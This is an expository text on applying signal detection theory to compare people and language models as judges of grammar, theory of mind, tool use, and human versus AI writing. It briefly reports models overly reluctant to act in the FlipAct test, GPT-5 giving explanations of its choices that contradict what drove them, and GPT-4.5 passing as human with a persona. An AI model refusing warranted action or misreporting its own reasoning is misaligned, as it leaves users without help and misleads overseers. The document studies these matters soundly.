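| Hit rate | .69 | .95 | .82 |
| False-alarm rate | .51 | .84 | .68 |
| d′ | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| c | −0.26 | −1.30 | −0.69 |

Davinci3 has the lowest accuracy but the highest d′. That reversal may be noise, since Dentella and colleagues calculated d′ for each phenomenon separately and found no difference between the models, with an average of 0.63. More importantly, removing the bias would hardly have helped. At a neutral criterion, davinci3 would have been right about 63% of the time instead of 56%. So both claims hold for these models when asked in this way, because they leaned towards "yes" and were also poor at telling the sentences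 apart.

The study also measured stability, meaning how often a judge gave the same answer when a sentence came up again. People were more stable than the models on ungrammatical sentences. But bias can increase stability, because a judge who always says "yes" never changes an answer. Davinci3 was the most stable model, and Dentella and colleagues thought its bias was the likely reason.

People and models took slightly different tests. Each model judged all 80 sentences ten times, randomly mixed, while each person judged only the ten sentences for one phenomenon, also ten times each. This probably made the difference between good and bad examples easier for people to notice, and their accuracy did improve with repetition. The researchers also excluded 14 people who failed simple attention checks. People had to press C for "correct" or N for "not correct", while the models could answer in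 their own words.

In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) removed the difference in answer options by telling the models to respond with C or N. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model they tested except davinci2. Davinci3 lost its bias but stayed near chance, so the new format changed its criterion without making it noticeably better at the task. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the people.

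Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key. Dentella's team counted "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of participants accepted sentences of this type. Other items used "themselves" for one person, which some participants rejected and others always accepted, perhaps because singular "themselves" is normal in their English. Some of the human "errors" may therefore be differences in dialect.

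### Single sentences and matched pairs

The larger disagreement was over a second analysis. Hu and colleagues argued that asking a model about grammar also tests whether it can interpret the phrase "grammatically correct". For each sentence, they wrote a second one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, and checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical version. On these pairs, davinci2 and davinci3 scored at or near 100% for most phenomena. The exception was sentences with clauses nested inside clauses, on which people were right only 47.1% of the time.

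Dentella's team replied that this was a double standard, first in the short response by Leivada and colleagues and then at length in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans* by Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024). People had judged sentences one at a time, while the models got credit for comparing two. To test the models on single sentences too, the team looked for a probability cut-off that would separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Even the best cut-off, chosen using the correct answers, classified only 60% of sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3. The figures for 13 other models ranged from 55% to 61%.

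*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can do so well on pairs and so badly on single sentences. A sentence's probability depends on both its grammar and how likely people are to express its message. GPT-2, for example, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about more than one moon.

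A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose correct grammar adds 2 to a sentence's log-probability on average, differences between messages have a standard deviation of 5, and all other variation has a standard deviation of 1. For single sentences, the total standard deviation is √(25 + 1), or about 5.1, so d′ is only 0.39 and a neutral cut-off would classify 58% of sentences correctly. In a matched pair, both sentences carry the same message, so the variation between messages cancels. The difference between the two sentences has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, and the grammatical sentence has the higher probability in Φ(2/√2), or 92%, of pairs.

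The real data show a smaller gap in the same direction. When the researchers pooled English sentences and ignored the pairing, none of their probability-based scores had an AUC above .75, but the models got about 80% of the matched pairs right. The usual link between AUC and forced-choice accuracy also doesn't hold for matched pairs, because it depends on the two items in a pair varying independently.

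Leivada and colleagues are therefore right that a model's score on matched pairs can't show that it judges single sentences as well as a person does. But they also inferred that models which need a pair to compare must lack knowledge of grammar. The 2026 analysis undermines this inference, because a probability can reflect grammar and still be a poor guide when messages vary. Hu and colleagues also have the stronger argument about answer options. Leivada and colleagues predicted that people would answer the same way if they typed their answers instead of pressing a key. They may be right about people, but the models' bias changed with the format.

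### GPT-4 on the same sentences

In *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (2024), Dentella, Günther and Leivada reran four of the eight phenomena with GPT-4, using the original open question. GPT-4 was right 80.3% of the time and people 76.1%. It did better than people on grammatical sentences, getting 93.5% correct, but worse on ungrammatical ones. The team took this as evidence that larger models still lack a human-like sensitivity to grammar.

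A bias towards answering "yes" would produce the same pattern. GPT-4's scores imply a hit rate of .935 and a false-alarm rate of about .33, so its d′ is 1.96 and its c is −0.54. An unbiased judge with the people's accuracy of 76.1% would have a d′ of 1.42. To match GPT-4's d′ at that accuracy, people would have to reject more than 96% of the ungrammatical sentences and accept only about 56% of the grammatical ones. That doesn't fit the team's description of the human answers as largely accurate on both kinds.

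It would still be premature to say that GPT-4 beat the typical person, because pooling people's answers can understate their ability. Suppose two people each have a d′ of 2, but one is strict (c = 1) and the other lax (c = −1). Their average hit rate is .74 and their average false-alarm rate is .26, which gives a pooled d′ of only 1.28. Evaluators should therefore calculate d′ for each person and then average the results. GPT-4 may also have had an unfair advantage, because the team had put the sentences online before testing it.

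All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are little guide to how current systems perform. But the faults in the comparison could recur with any model.

### When the right answer is always "no"

Response bias distorts results most when every item has the same correct answer. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared people with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people think and feel. In one test, the judge reads stories that each contain a faux pas. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and hopes that Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new. The correct answer to the key question in every story was "no".

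LLaMA2 got full marks in 14 of its 15 runs and beat the 51 people who took the test. GPT-4 scored well below people, and GPT-3.5 got almost everything wrong. This was surprising because LLaMA2 was otherwise the weakest of the three models and GPT-4 matched or beat people on every other test.

A judge who always answers "no" gets full marks on such a test, just like one who understands every story. Without stories in which the speaker did know, the false-alarm rate can't be measured, so a perfect score is compatible with any d′, including zero. The same study's false-belief test avoided this problem. It included both stories in which someone moves an object while its owner is away and stories in which the object stays where it was, so a judge could not get full marks by always naming one kind of location.

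When the GPT models answered wrongly, they usually said that the story didn't give enough information. They said that the speaker knew in only two of 349 responses. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations: the models couldn't infer what the speaker knew, they saw several possibilities but couldn't rank them, or they could identify the most likely one but wouldn't commit to it. To test these explanations, the researchers asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then answered every question correctly, which supports the third explanation.

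The correct answer was still always the same, so a bias towards "didn't know" could also have produced this result. The researchers therefore wrote three versions of six new stories. In one the speaker probably didn't know, in another the speaker probably did, and the third gave no hint either way. They gave these to 900 more people and collected 270 responses from each model.

Like people, GPT-4 answered "didn't know" more often than in the neutral version when the story suggested that the speaker didn't know, and "knew" more often when it suggested that the speaker did. It was still more cautious than people, giving unsure answers in 42 of 90 neutral cases, against 28 of 303 for people. LLaMA2 showed some sensitivity to the story, answering "didn't know" more often for the faux pas than for the neutral version. But its answers didn't differ reliably between the neutral version and the one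 in which the speaker knew.

That last result is weak evidence by itself, because the data favoured "no difference" over "a difference" by less than two to one. The researchers got more informative answers when they asked whether anyone in the story had said something they shouldn't have. The table gives the share of "yes" answers.

| | Faux pas | Neutral | Speaker knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 19% | 30% |
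| GPT-4 | 100% | 15% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 71% | 88% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the test had contained only faux pas stories, all three models would have beaten people on this question. With the neutral stories as non-targets, people have a d′ of about 1.85 and almost no bias. LLaMA2 answered "yes" every time and didn't distinguish the stories at all. The follow-up experiments therefore traced both surprising results mainly to response bias. LLaMA2 had a bias that raised its score on the original test, while GPT-4 was reluctant to commit to an answer, which lowered its score.

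The study also shows why evaluators need to test people even when the right answer seems obvious. Earlier researchers had changed details of false-belief stories, for example by making a container transparent, and taken models' mistakes as a sign that the models lacked theory of mind. Strachan and colleagues gave such variations to 757 people, who failed on half of them too.

A later study, *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026), gave GPT-4 a faux pas test with different stories and slightly different questions. The model got nearly full marks in both English and German, although it still hedged many of its answers. Its poor result in the earlier study therefore did not reflect a fixed limit. But a high score on faux pas stories can't be interpreted without the false-alarm rate on stories that contain no faux pas.

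### Practice for people but not for models

The comparison on nested sentences that Andrew Lampinen challenged began with a single-item test in Italian. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues showed 61 students sentences one word at a time and asked whether each sentence was correct. Some contained a verb that didn't agree with its subject, as in "the brother that the student welcome loves the farmers". The students practised on 40 sentences at the start of each of two sessions and learned after every answer whether it was right.

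The neural network in the study had no such practice, and the researchers also scored it differently. They checked whether it gave the correct form of the verb a higher probability than the wrong form, which is a forced choice with a chance level of 50%. For the students, they counted only missed agreement errors. They left out false alarms because when someone rejects a correct sentence, there is no way to tell which verb was responsible.

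A miss rate, however, has no fixed chance level. A third of the 540 sentences were correct, a third had an agreement error, and the rest were fillers with various other mistakes. If every filler contained a mistake, a student who guessed "incorrect" two-thirds of the time would miss only a third of the agreement errors without understanding any sentence. Students could have learned this proportion from the feedback. On the hardest type of sentence, they did only slightly better than 50%, so a modest bias toward answering "incorrect" could account for their apparent success.

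*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) then tested four GPT-2 models in English. The models made almost no mistakes when the inner subject stood next to its verb. But adding three words between them, as in "the keys that the man near the cabinet holds", lowered the models' accuracy to below chance in one condition. The human data came from the Italian experiment, so people and models differed in language as well as practice.

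Lampinen gave Chinchilla, a larger model, several example sentences before each test sentence. Chinchilla then did better than people even in the hardest conditions, according to *Language Models as Models of Language*. Lampinen also reanalysed the students' answers and found that, despite their training, they were near chance the first few times they met a difficult structure. But giving the model and people similar practice doesn't ensure that they are scored the same way, so it is safer to conclude that examples removed the model's failure than that the model surpassed people.

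Newer models still make more errors as nesting deepens. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) asked models open questions about nested sentences, such as "Who chased the cat?", which avoids any bias towards "yes". The accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (all since overtaken) fell from about 80% with one nested clause to between 24% and 52% with six. Accuracy improved when models could reason before answering, which counts against the argument that people can work out such sentences with more time but models can't.

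Madhusudan and colleagues also compared sentences about likely events with sentences about unlikely ones, such as a mailman seating a waiter. The models did better on likely events, and the gap grew with the depth of nesting. For people, likelihood helped at some depths and hurt at others. However, the human results come from only 24 volunteers and eight sentences, one likely and one unlikely at each of four depths, so a single odd sentence could look like an effect of depth.

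### Measuring the decision to act

All these tests sort items into targets and non-targets, so the criterion, c, depends on which items the evaluators chose. If they replace the non-targets with ones that look more like targets, c changes even if the judge applies the same standard. A c of 0.3 on two benchmarks can therefore reflect different standards.

Dong and colleagues built a test called FlipAct to give the criterion a common scale. Each question describes a physical situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool would be wise. A rule calculates how much the tool would help. Let v be the number of steps by which the situation departs from normal, with a minus sign for too little and a plus sign for too much, and let m be the change that the tool makes. The evidence for acting is

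ΔU = |v| − |v + m|

and the correct answer is "yes" if ΔU is above zero. For example, a humidifier that adds two steps of moisture brings a very dry room (v = −2) back to normal, so ΔU is 2. In a dangerously wet room (v = 3) it makes matters worse, and ΔU is −2. An industrial dehumidifier that removes three steps has the opposite effects. The four questions need the same knowledge about tools, but the right answer flips with the state of the room. Every situation also has as many "yes" questions as "no" questions, so a model can't succeed by reacting to the situation alone.

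The researchers then fitted a curve to each model's answers:

P(yes) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(ΔU − τ)))

The slope, a, measures sensitivity, because a model that separates helpful actions from harmful ones has a steep curve. The criterion, τ, is the value of ΔU at which the fitted chance of a "yes" is one half. By the rule's standard, a model with a positive τ is too reluctant to act.

Dong and colleagues fitted 44 open models and found that larger models in the same family were usually more sensitive. In the Qwen3 family, the slope rose from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion. The sensitivity ranking also agreed with the ranking by d′ on three of four other benchmarks about when to act. The criterion was less predictable. Of the 21 models whose criterion the researchers could estimate well, 18 were too reluctant to act. Two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model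 had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10, so an update can turn a reluctant model into an overeager one without changing its size.

The scale doesn't work entirely as intended. The models responded to whether an action helped but not to how much, and none said "yes" reliably more often when ΔU was 3 than when it was 1. In nine of the 21 models, the share of "yes" answers never reached one half, so τ comes only from where the fitted curve crosses that level. Dong and colleagues therefore rely only on the sign and rank of τ. τ also didn't consistently predict a model's criterion on other benchmarks, which limits what an evaluator can infer from it about a different task.

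The models often accepted actions with a ΔU of zero, such as using the humidifier in a slightly dry room, which would leave it slightly wet. The rule counts this as a mistake, but Dong and colleagues say their data can't show whether the models or the rule put the boundary in the wrong place. Testing people on these questions could help settle this. If most people also accepted such actions, the error would more likely be in the rule.

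### What a single-item test needs

A single-item test can measure a judge's criterion for answering "yes", which a forced-choice test largely hides. To do so, it must include both items that have the property being judged and items that lack it, and the two kinds should differ only in that property. If all the ungrammatical sentences were long, for example, a judge could succeed by rejecting long sentences.

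People and models also need identical answer options. If a model can say "it is unclear", people should also be able to, and evaluators should decide before the test how to score that answer. They can count it as a "no", or require a choice between the two likelier answers as Strachan and colleagues did, but they should apply the same rule to people and models. Even switching from free text to C or N can alter a model's bias, so evaluators should try more than one format before calling a bias a property of the model.

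Evaluators should report the hit rate, the false-alarm rate, d′ and c for each model and each person. Reporting accuracy separately for the two kinds of item, as Dentella and colleagues did, is a good start because it lets readers calculate the other measures. But a lower score on one kind of item isn't evidence of a missing ability until evaluators have accounted for the criterion.

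## Experiments that ask for a choice between two items

Forced-choice tests are attractive for comparing people with models because they keep a tendency to answer "yes" from affecting the score. A smaller advantage is that they need slightly fewer participants than single-item tests to detect an effect of the same size (Düvel and Kopiez, 2022, *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*).

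They also point out that researchers sometimes use the name "two-alternative forced choice" for the wrong test. A judge who sees one message and must answer "person" or "AI" has two alternatives and has to choose, but that is still a single-item test. Someone misled by the label might wrongly assume that the bias towards "yes" has gone, or divide d′ by √2 when they shouldn't.

### Position bias

Forced choice does not remove position bias, a tendency to pick the first or second item regardless of content. A judge who can't tell the messages apart but picks the first one 80% of the time will score 80% if the AI-written message always comes first.

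People have such biases too. *Contradictory Behavioral Biases Result from the Influence of Past Stimuli on Perception* cites experiments that found several kinds of bias when people compared two stimuli presented one after the other, such as two tones.

The remedy is counterbalancing, which means showing every pair in both orders equally often. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in each order. When the AI-written message comes first, the judge picks the first message 90 times and is right 90 times. When it comes second, the judge picks the first message 40 times and is right 60 times. Overall accuracy is 75%, with both orders counted equally. Counting "first" as a "yes" gives a hit rate of .90 and a false-alarm rate of .40, so c is −0.51, a clear bias towards the first position. This bias still lowers accuracy, because without it the judge would have been right about 78% of the time.

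Language models can have very strong position biases. *BayesJudge* (2026) had three models compare text summaries in both orders and counted the cases where a model chose the same position both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position in 794 of 795 such cases, GPT-4o-mini in 273 of 300, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 68 of 106. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Order also matters more for some tasks and levels of difficulty than others, according to *DIAL* (2026). Evaluators therefore have to measure a model's position bias on their own test rather than rely on published figures.

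Evaluators need to know which position a judge favours, as well as how often its verdict fails to reverse when the two items are swapped. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found failure rates of 25% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44% for a small Qwen model and 76% for a small Llama model. Some of these failures may be noise rather than a preference for one position, because a judge who tossed a coin would contradict itself on about half the pairs.

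### People and GPT models on the same pairs

In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) gave people and GPT models the same forced-choice test. In each trial, the judge read a short story about deception, irony or a misunderstanding, then two answers to a question about what a character was thinking. A person had written one answer and a GPT model the other. Both answers were correct, so the judge couldn't tell them apart by looking for a mistake. Some judges had to find the AI's answer and others the human's.

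In the first series, 1,904 people and GPT-4 judged 119 pairs that each included an answer by GPT-4 from the theory-of-mind study by Strachan and colleagues. In the second series, 1,920 people and GPT-5 judged 120 new pairs that each included an answer by GPT-5. Every pair appeared in both orders and under both instructions, and each combination got four judgments from people and four from the model.

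The first two rows of the table give the published d′ values. The other two rows follow from them.

| | People, GPT-4 text | GPT-4, GPT-4 text | People, GPT-5 text | GPT-5, GPT-5 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′, "find the AI" | 1.36 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 2.09 |
| d′, "find the human" | 1.10 | −1.11 | 0.27 | 2.01 |
| Average of the two | 1.23 | −0.16 | 0.52 | 2.05 |
| Half the difference | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

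People did better than GPT-4 and worse than GPT-5 under both instructions.

GPT-4 also had a strong bias towards the first position. Its average c was −0.715 when it had to find the AI's answer and −0.37 when it had to find the human's. Putting the first average back into the formulas suggests that GPT-4 found the AI's answer about 87% of the time when it came first and 37% of the time when it came second. Testing only one order could therefore have made GPT-4 look excellent or terrible at the task, depending on the order. People had no consistent position bias in the first series, and GPT-5 had almost none when it looked for the AI's answer (c = 0.02).

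GPT-4's score of −1.11 means that it reliably picked the AI's answer when asked for the human's. Zhao and colleagues traced this to length. GPT-4's answers were usually longer than people's, and as a judge it favored the longer answer whether it was asked to find the AI's or the human's.

GPT-4 may therefore have tended to choose the longer answer whichever question it was asked. If such a preference raises d′ on one task and lowers it by the same amount on the other, the average of the two scores measures how well the judge does what it was asked, and half the difference measures the preference. On that assumption, GPT-4's preference is 0.95 and its ability is about zero. Its 0.79 on the "find the AI" task is then little evidence that it can detect AI text, and people's lead over it was larger than that task alone suggests. Asking the question both ways can reveal such a preference, but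 counterbalancing the order can't, because the longer answer stays longer in either position.

### Why people did worse on GPT-5's answers

People's scores could have dropped because GPT-5's answers were nearly the same as human ones, or because people missed the differences. To find out, Zhao and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to distinguish AI answers from human ones using 12 features, such as length, punctuation and typing errors. It was right 98.3% of the time for GPT-4's answers and 92.5% for GPT-5's. GPT-5's answers were harder to identify, but they still contained plenty of evidence that they were not human.

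Participants still gave weight to length, although it no longer distinguished GPT-5's answers from human ones, and made little use of punctuation and typing errors, which did. People who often used chatbots were better at picking out GPT-5's answers, but not at picking out the human ones. A baseline from heavy chatbot users could therefore be higher than one from the general public.

The researchers also asked the judges to explain their choices. GPT-5 mentioned many of the features that predicted its choices, but often reversed their direction. For example, it described greater detail as a sign of AI, although it tended to judge more detailed writing as human. People's explanations matched their choices better. Even when a judge is accurate, its explanations may not show how it decides.

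### One judgment per person and a ceiling on d′

Each person made only one judgment, so people couldn't learn from earlier pairs. The models couldn't either, because they received each pair separately, so the comparison was fair in this respect. One judgment isn't enough to calculate d′, so Zhao and colleagues calculated it for each pair from the answers of eight different people under each instruction, then averaged across pairs.

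The human score therefore describes a group, and can't show what proportion of people would have matched GPT-5. As with the pooled grammar judgments, it may also understate what individuals can do, in this case because some people may lean towards the first answer and others towards the second.

Calculating d′ pair by pair also puts a ceiling on it. For each pair and instruction, the judge has four trials with the target first and four with the target second. The Hautus correction turns a perfect record into a hit rate of 4.5 ÷ 5 = .9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.5 ÷ 5 = .1. The highest possible d′ is therefore

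z(.9) − z(.1) = 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56

GPT-5's 2.09 is about four-fifths of that ceiling, which lowers high scores more than low ones. A judge with a 92% chance of being right on every trial would have a d′ of 2.81 with many trials per pair, but would average 2.10 in groups of four, close to GPT-5's score. A judge who was right 66% of the time would drop only from 0.83 to 0.75, close to people's score for finding GPT-5's answers. So the ceiling doesn't explain GPT-5's lead, and probably makes it look smaller than it is.

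The published values also aren't on the same scale as d′ from a single-item test. Zhao and colleagues describe d′ as z(H) − z(F), with no division by √2. They can't have divided, because that would have lowered the highest possible score to 1.81, and GPT-5 scored above that on both tasks. After division, the scores for finding the AI are 0.96 for people and 0.56 for GPT-4 in the first series, and 0.54 for people and 1.48 for GPT-5 in the second. The rankings stay the same because the people and the models took the same test.

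### Judges that read their own text

GPT-4 and GPT-5 each judged only pairs that included their own answers, so the judge and the source of the text changed together between the two series. The rise from 0.79 to 2.09 could mean that GPT-5 is better at detecting AI text in general, or that it is good at recognising its own style. Easier texts are unlikely to explain the rise, since both people and the statistical model did worse on the second set.

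Having each model judge the other's answers would help separate these explanations, and having both judge answers from an unrelated model would help more. Until someone does this, the experiment supports the claim that GPT-5 beat these people on these pairs, but not that it is generally better than people at detecting AI writing.

### Turing tests with two witnesses

The best-known forced-choice test in AI is the original Turing test. An interrogator chats with a person and a machine at the same time and then decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 such games of up to five minutes with students and online workers. The preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), covers these games, and the published version adds 396 games that lasted 15 minutes.

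In earlier two-party tests, the interrogator met one witness and had to say whether it was human. Interrogators called GPT-4o human 77% of the time in one such test, but Jones and Bergen explain that the interrogators might have been inclined to call everyone human. With two witnesses, interrogators know that exactly one is a person and can compare the two directly.

GPT-4.5 still persuaded interrogators that it was the human in 73% of games when told to play an introverted young person who used slang. LLaMa-3.1-405B won 56% with the same persona. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won 36% and LLaMa-3.1-405B won 38%. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%, so interrogators could detect a weak imitation. In the 15-minute games, GPT-5 won 59% with the persona.

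GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% means that interrogators were right only 27% of the time, which gives a d′ of about −0.87 on the single-item scale. Indistinguishability would give a d′ of zero. Interrogators were picking up on a consistent difference between GPT-4.5 and the people, but they usually mistook the model for the human. Jones and Bergen suggest that the model matched interrogators' idea of a human better than real people did. They also note that the people might have done as well if they had been told to play the same character, so elicitation was unequal between the two kinds of witness.

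This experiment compares people and models as witnesses. All the interrogators were people, so it can't show which side judges better.

Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave models 557 pairs of these conversations and asked which witness was human. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time and GPT-5.5 76%, compared with 55% for the original interrogators. But the interrogators chose the questions and had to chat with both witnesses at once under a time limit, whereas the models read finished transcripts. A fair baseline would need new people to read the same transcripts.

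The ranking also depends on the witnesses. When the AI used the persona, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 96% to 59%, GPT-5.5 from 93% to 58%, and people from 69% to 40%. The best judges were also newer than the AI witnesses, so they may have been trained on text by those witnesses.

Scores near 50% are especially hard to interpret here. Because the human conversation came first in about half the pairs, a strong position bias would pull any judge's accuracy towards 50%. GPT-4 scored 48%, and the same version had leaned towards the first answer in work by Zhao and colleagues. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 47% or less, and it had almost always leaned towards the second position in *BayesJudge*. Reporting accuracy separately for each order would show how much position bias affected these scores.

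The benchmark also shows how much the format alone can change a score. GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, was right about 77% of the time when it classified the witnesses one by one. When Hager and colleagues used its ratings to pick the more likely human in each pair, accuracy rose to 89%. Signal detection theory predicts most of this increase, because an unbiased judge with 77% accuracy on single items has a d′ of about 1.50 and should get about 86% of pairs right. The remaining three points could come from a poorly placed cut-off or from evidence that doesn't fit the equal-variance model. If people had judged single conversations while GPTZero judged pairs, the detector would have gained 12 points from the format.

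### Large studies that show one answer at a time

Two other studies had both people and models act as judges, but with single items.

*GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) used 500 transcripts of two-party Turing tests, half of them with human witnesses. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and about ten of 109 students judged whether the witness in each transcript was a human or an AI. The students were right 48.6% of the time, GPT-4 36.4% and GPT-3.5 31.4%. Because everyone answered the same question about the same transcripts, the students and models can be compared, provided that the comparison accounts for response bias. The published percentages imply that the students had a d′ of about −0.07 and leaned towards "human" (c = −0.24, counting "human" as "yes"). GPT-4 had almost no bias but a d′ of −0.70, so it tended to mistake people for AI and AI for people.

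However, the students had practice that the models did not. Each student judged 50 transcripts in a row and improved along the way, even without feedback, while the models saw each transcript separately. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a random 50 transcripts in series, with its earlier verdicts still in view, its accuracy rose to 58%. The students' overall accuracy was 48.6%, so GPT-4 was about nine points ahead with similar practice. The researchers described GPT-4's accuracy as almost identical to the students' 58.2%, but that figure is how often the students recognised human witnesses. Fifty transcripts are too few to confirm GPT-4's lead, since a score of 58% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 44% to 71%.

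Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran a much larger study, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, with 1,916 human judges, 10 AI judges and more than 72,000 trials. The judges decided whether a person or a machine had produced an image caption, a word association, a conversation or one of three kinds of response to a picture. Zhang and colleagues call the test "two-alternative forced-choice", but judges saw one response at a time, so it is the kind of mislabelled single-item test that Düvel and Kopiez describe.

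People correctly identified 67% of the human captions and 46% of the machine ones. Counting "human" as "yes", that gives a d′ of 0.34 and a c of −0.27. A simple classifier identified 72% and 83%, for a d′ of 1.54. The classifier did far better, but it had learned from thousands of labelled captions and the people from none. Zhang and colleagues therefore retrained the classifiers on only as many examples as they gave people in a separate experiment with feedback. For captions, that was 40 examples, and people then did better than the classifier. The classifier still did better on word associations. They did about equally well on conversations, where people read the whole exchange and the classifier read a single sentence.

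ChatGPT had no special training, so it is more comparable to untrained people. It did nearly ten percentage points worse than they did on captions, even though its prompt showed seven captions of the same image together and people saw one at a time. It did slightly better than people on word associations. The study doesn't support a general ranking of people and AI as judges, because the result changes with the task and with how much practice each side gets.

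Zhang and colleagues also ran a small live test with two witnesses, in which judges identified GPT-3.5 every time. The judges could ask whatever they liked, the model sometimes said it was an AI, and its timing and the length of its replies also gave it away, so the result shouldn't be credited to the paired format. When a Llama model without safeguards replaced GPT-3.5, the judges no longer identified the AI every time.

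A live test can treat human and AI judges alike. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into anonymous group chats of four. After three minutes, everyone had to name the humans in the room. People and models got the same messages and the same question. But nobody knew how many humans there were, so judges could name everyone or no one, and their answers were again subject to response bias. Judges in the same room also faced slightly different tests, because each classified the other three members.

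### Monitoring without a matched pair

Düvel and Kopiez give the example of a listener who wonders whether a recording used a real guitar amplifier or a digital imitation. The listener normally hears only one version of the song. Monitoring is usually similar, because a suspicious message seldom comes with a second one known to be of the other kind.

A high forced-choice score can therefore overstate how well a judge would classify single messages. Under the equal-variance assumption, a judge that is right on 92% of pairs, roughly GPT-5's level in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, has a single-item d′ of √2 × z(.92), or 1.99. If it is set to wrongly flag only 1% of human-written messages, it will catch about 37% of the AI-written ones. If one message in a hundred is AI-written, almost three-quarters of the messages it flags will be human-written.

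Even 37% may be too high for this judge. Both answers in each of Zhao and colleagues' pairs were about the same story, so differences between stories cancelled out, as differences in meaning do in matched pairs of sentences. In a stream of unrelated messages, differences in subject would add to the noise.

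## Studies that compare confidence ratings with right-or-wrong answers

A program that detects AI-written text usually gives each message a score, while people in experiments often answer only "yes" or "no". Researchers who compare the two may therefore measure the program by AUC and the people by accuracy. On a test with equal numbers of AI-written and human-written messages, a judge's AUC is normally higher than the same judge's accuracy, so the program can appear better even when the two are equally good.

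### Five numbers that are easy to confuse

Suppose 17 people judge the 200 messages from the worked example, half of which are AI-written. After each answer, they rate their confidence that it is right, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. One participant gets 160 right, so her accuracy is 80%, but her mean confidence is 90%.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A perfectly calibrated judge is right on 90% of the answers she rates at 90%, on 60% of those she rates at 60%, and so on. A judge whose mean confidence is ten percentage points above her accuracy is overconfident on average, but an average gap of zero wouldn't prove good calibration. Suppose she rated half her answers at 50% and got them all right, and rated the other half at 100% and got only half of them right. Her mean confidence and her accuracy would both be 75%, even though her confidence was off by 50 percentage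 points in each half.

To calculate AUC, researchers need a rating of how likely each message is to be AI-written. They can get one by combining the answer with the confidence, so that "yes, 90% sure" becomes 90 and "no, 90% sure" becomes 10. AUC depends only on the order of these ratings, so halving them all would leave it unchanged, although the ratings would no longer make sense as probabilities.

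If 12 of the 17 people call a message AI-written, the share who say "yes" is 71%. This share describes a whole group's answers about one message, so it isn't comparable with a model's statement that it is 71% sure. All 17 people could notice the same weak clue and narrowly decide on "yes", which would make the share 100% even if each of them was only 55% sure.

### Two equal judges, two different scores

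Suppose a person and a model both have a d′ of 1.68 and no response bias. The person answers yes or no and has an accuracy of .80, while the model rates each message and has an AUC of .88. The model's eight-point lead comes entirely from the difference in scoring.

A worse model could also match the person's score. An AUC of .80 corresponds to a d′ of only 1.19, and an unbiased judge with that d′ would get 72% of the messages right. Response bias further widens the gap between AUC and accuracy, because it lowers accuracy without changing AUC. If the person were reluctant to accuse anyone of using AI (c = 1), their accuracy would fall to 70%, while the AUC from their ratings would still be .88.

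### Models that almost never said "AI"

A pilot study by Laubrock shows how large this difference can be. Students wrote short German chat messages, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote others on the same topics. Four commercial models, including those two, then judged each message under five versions of the prompt and rated their confidence.

Under every prompt, each model identified at most 16% of the AI-written messages as AI. The two models that had written the messages did no better on their own, identifying at most 7% and 14% of them. Even with no false alarms, a 16% hit rate gives a balanced accuracy of only 58%, so anyone looking only at the yes-or-no answers would conclude that all four models were close to useless.

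The confidence ratings separated the models clearly. The ranges below cover the five prompts.

| Judge | AUC |
|---|---|
| People, in a separate experiment | .82 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | .69 to .90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .63 to .76 |
| GPT-5.4 | .53 to .73 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | .20 to .34 |

With its best prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 gave ratings that separated AI-written messages from human ones better than people's ratings did. Its AUC of .90 corresponds to a d′ of 1.81, so with a neutral criterion it should have been right about 82% of the time, compared with about 74% for an unbiased judge with the people's AUC. But its criterion was so strict that it almost never answered "AI", even when its ratings distinguished the messages. GPT-5.4-mini answered "AI" just as rarely, but a better criterion wouldn't have helped it because its ratings put human messages above AI-written ones.

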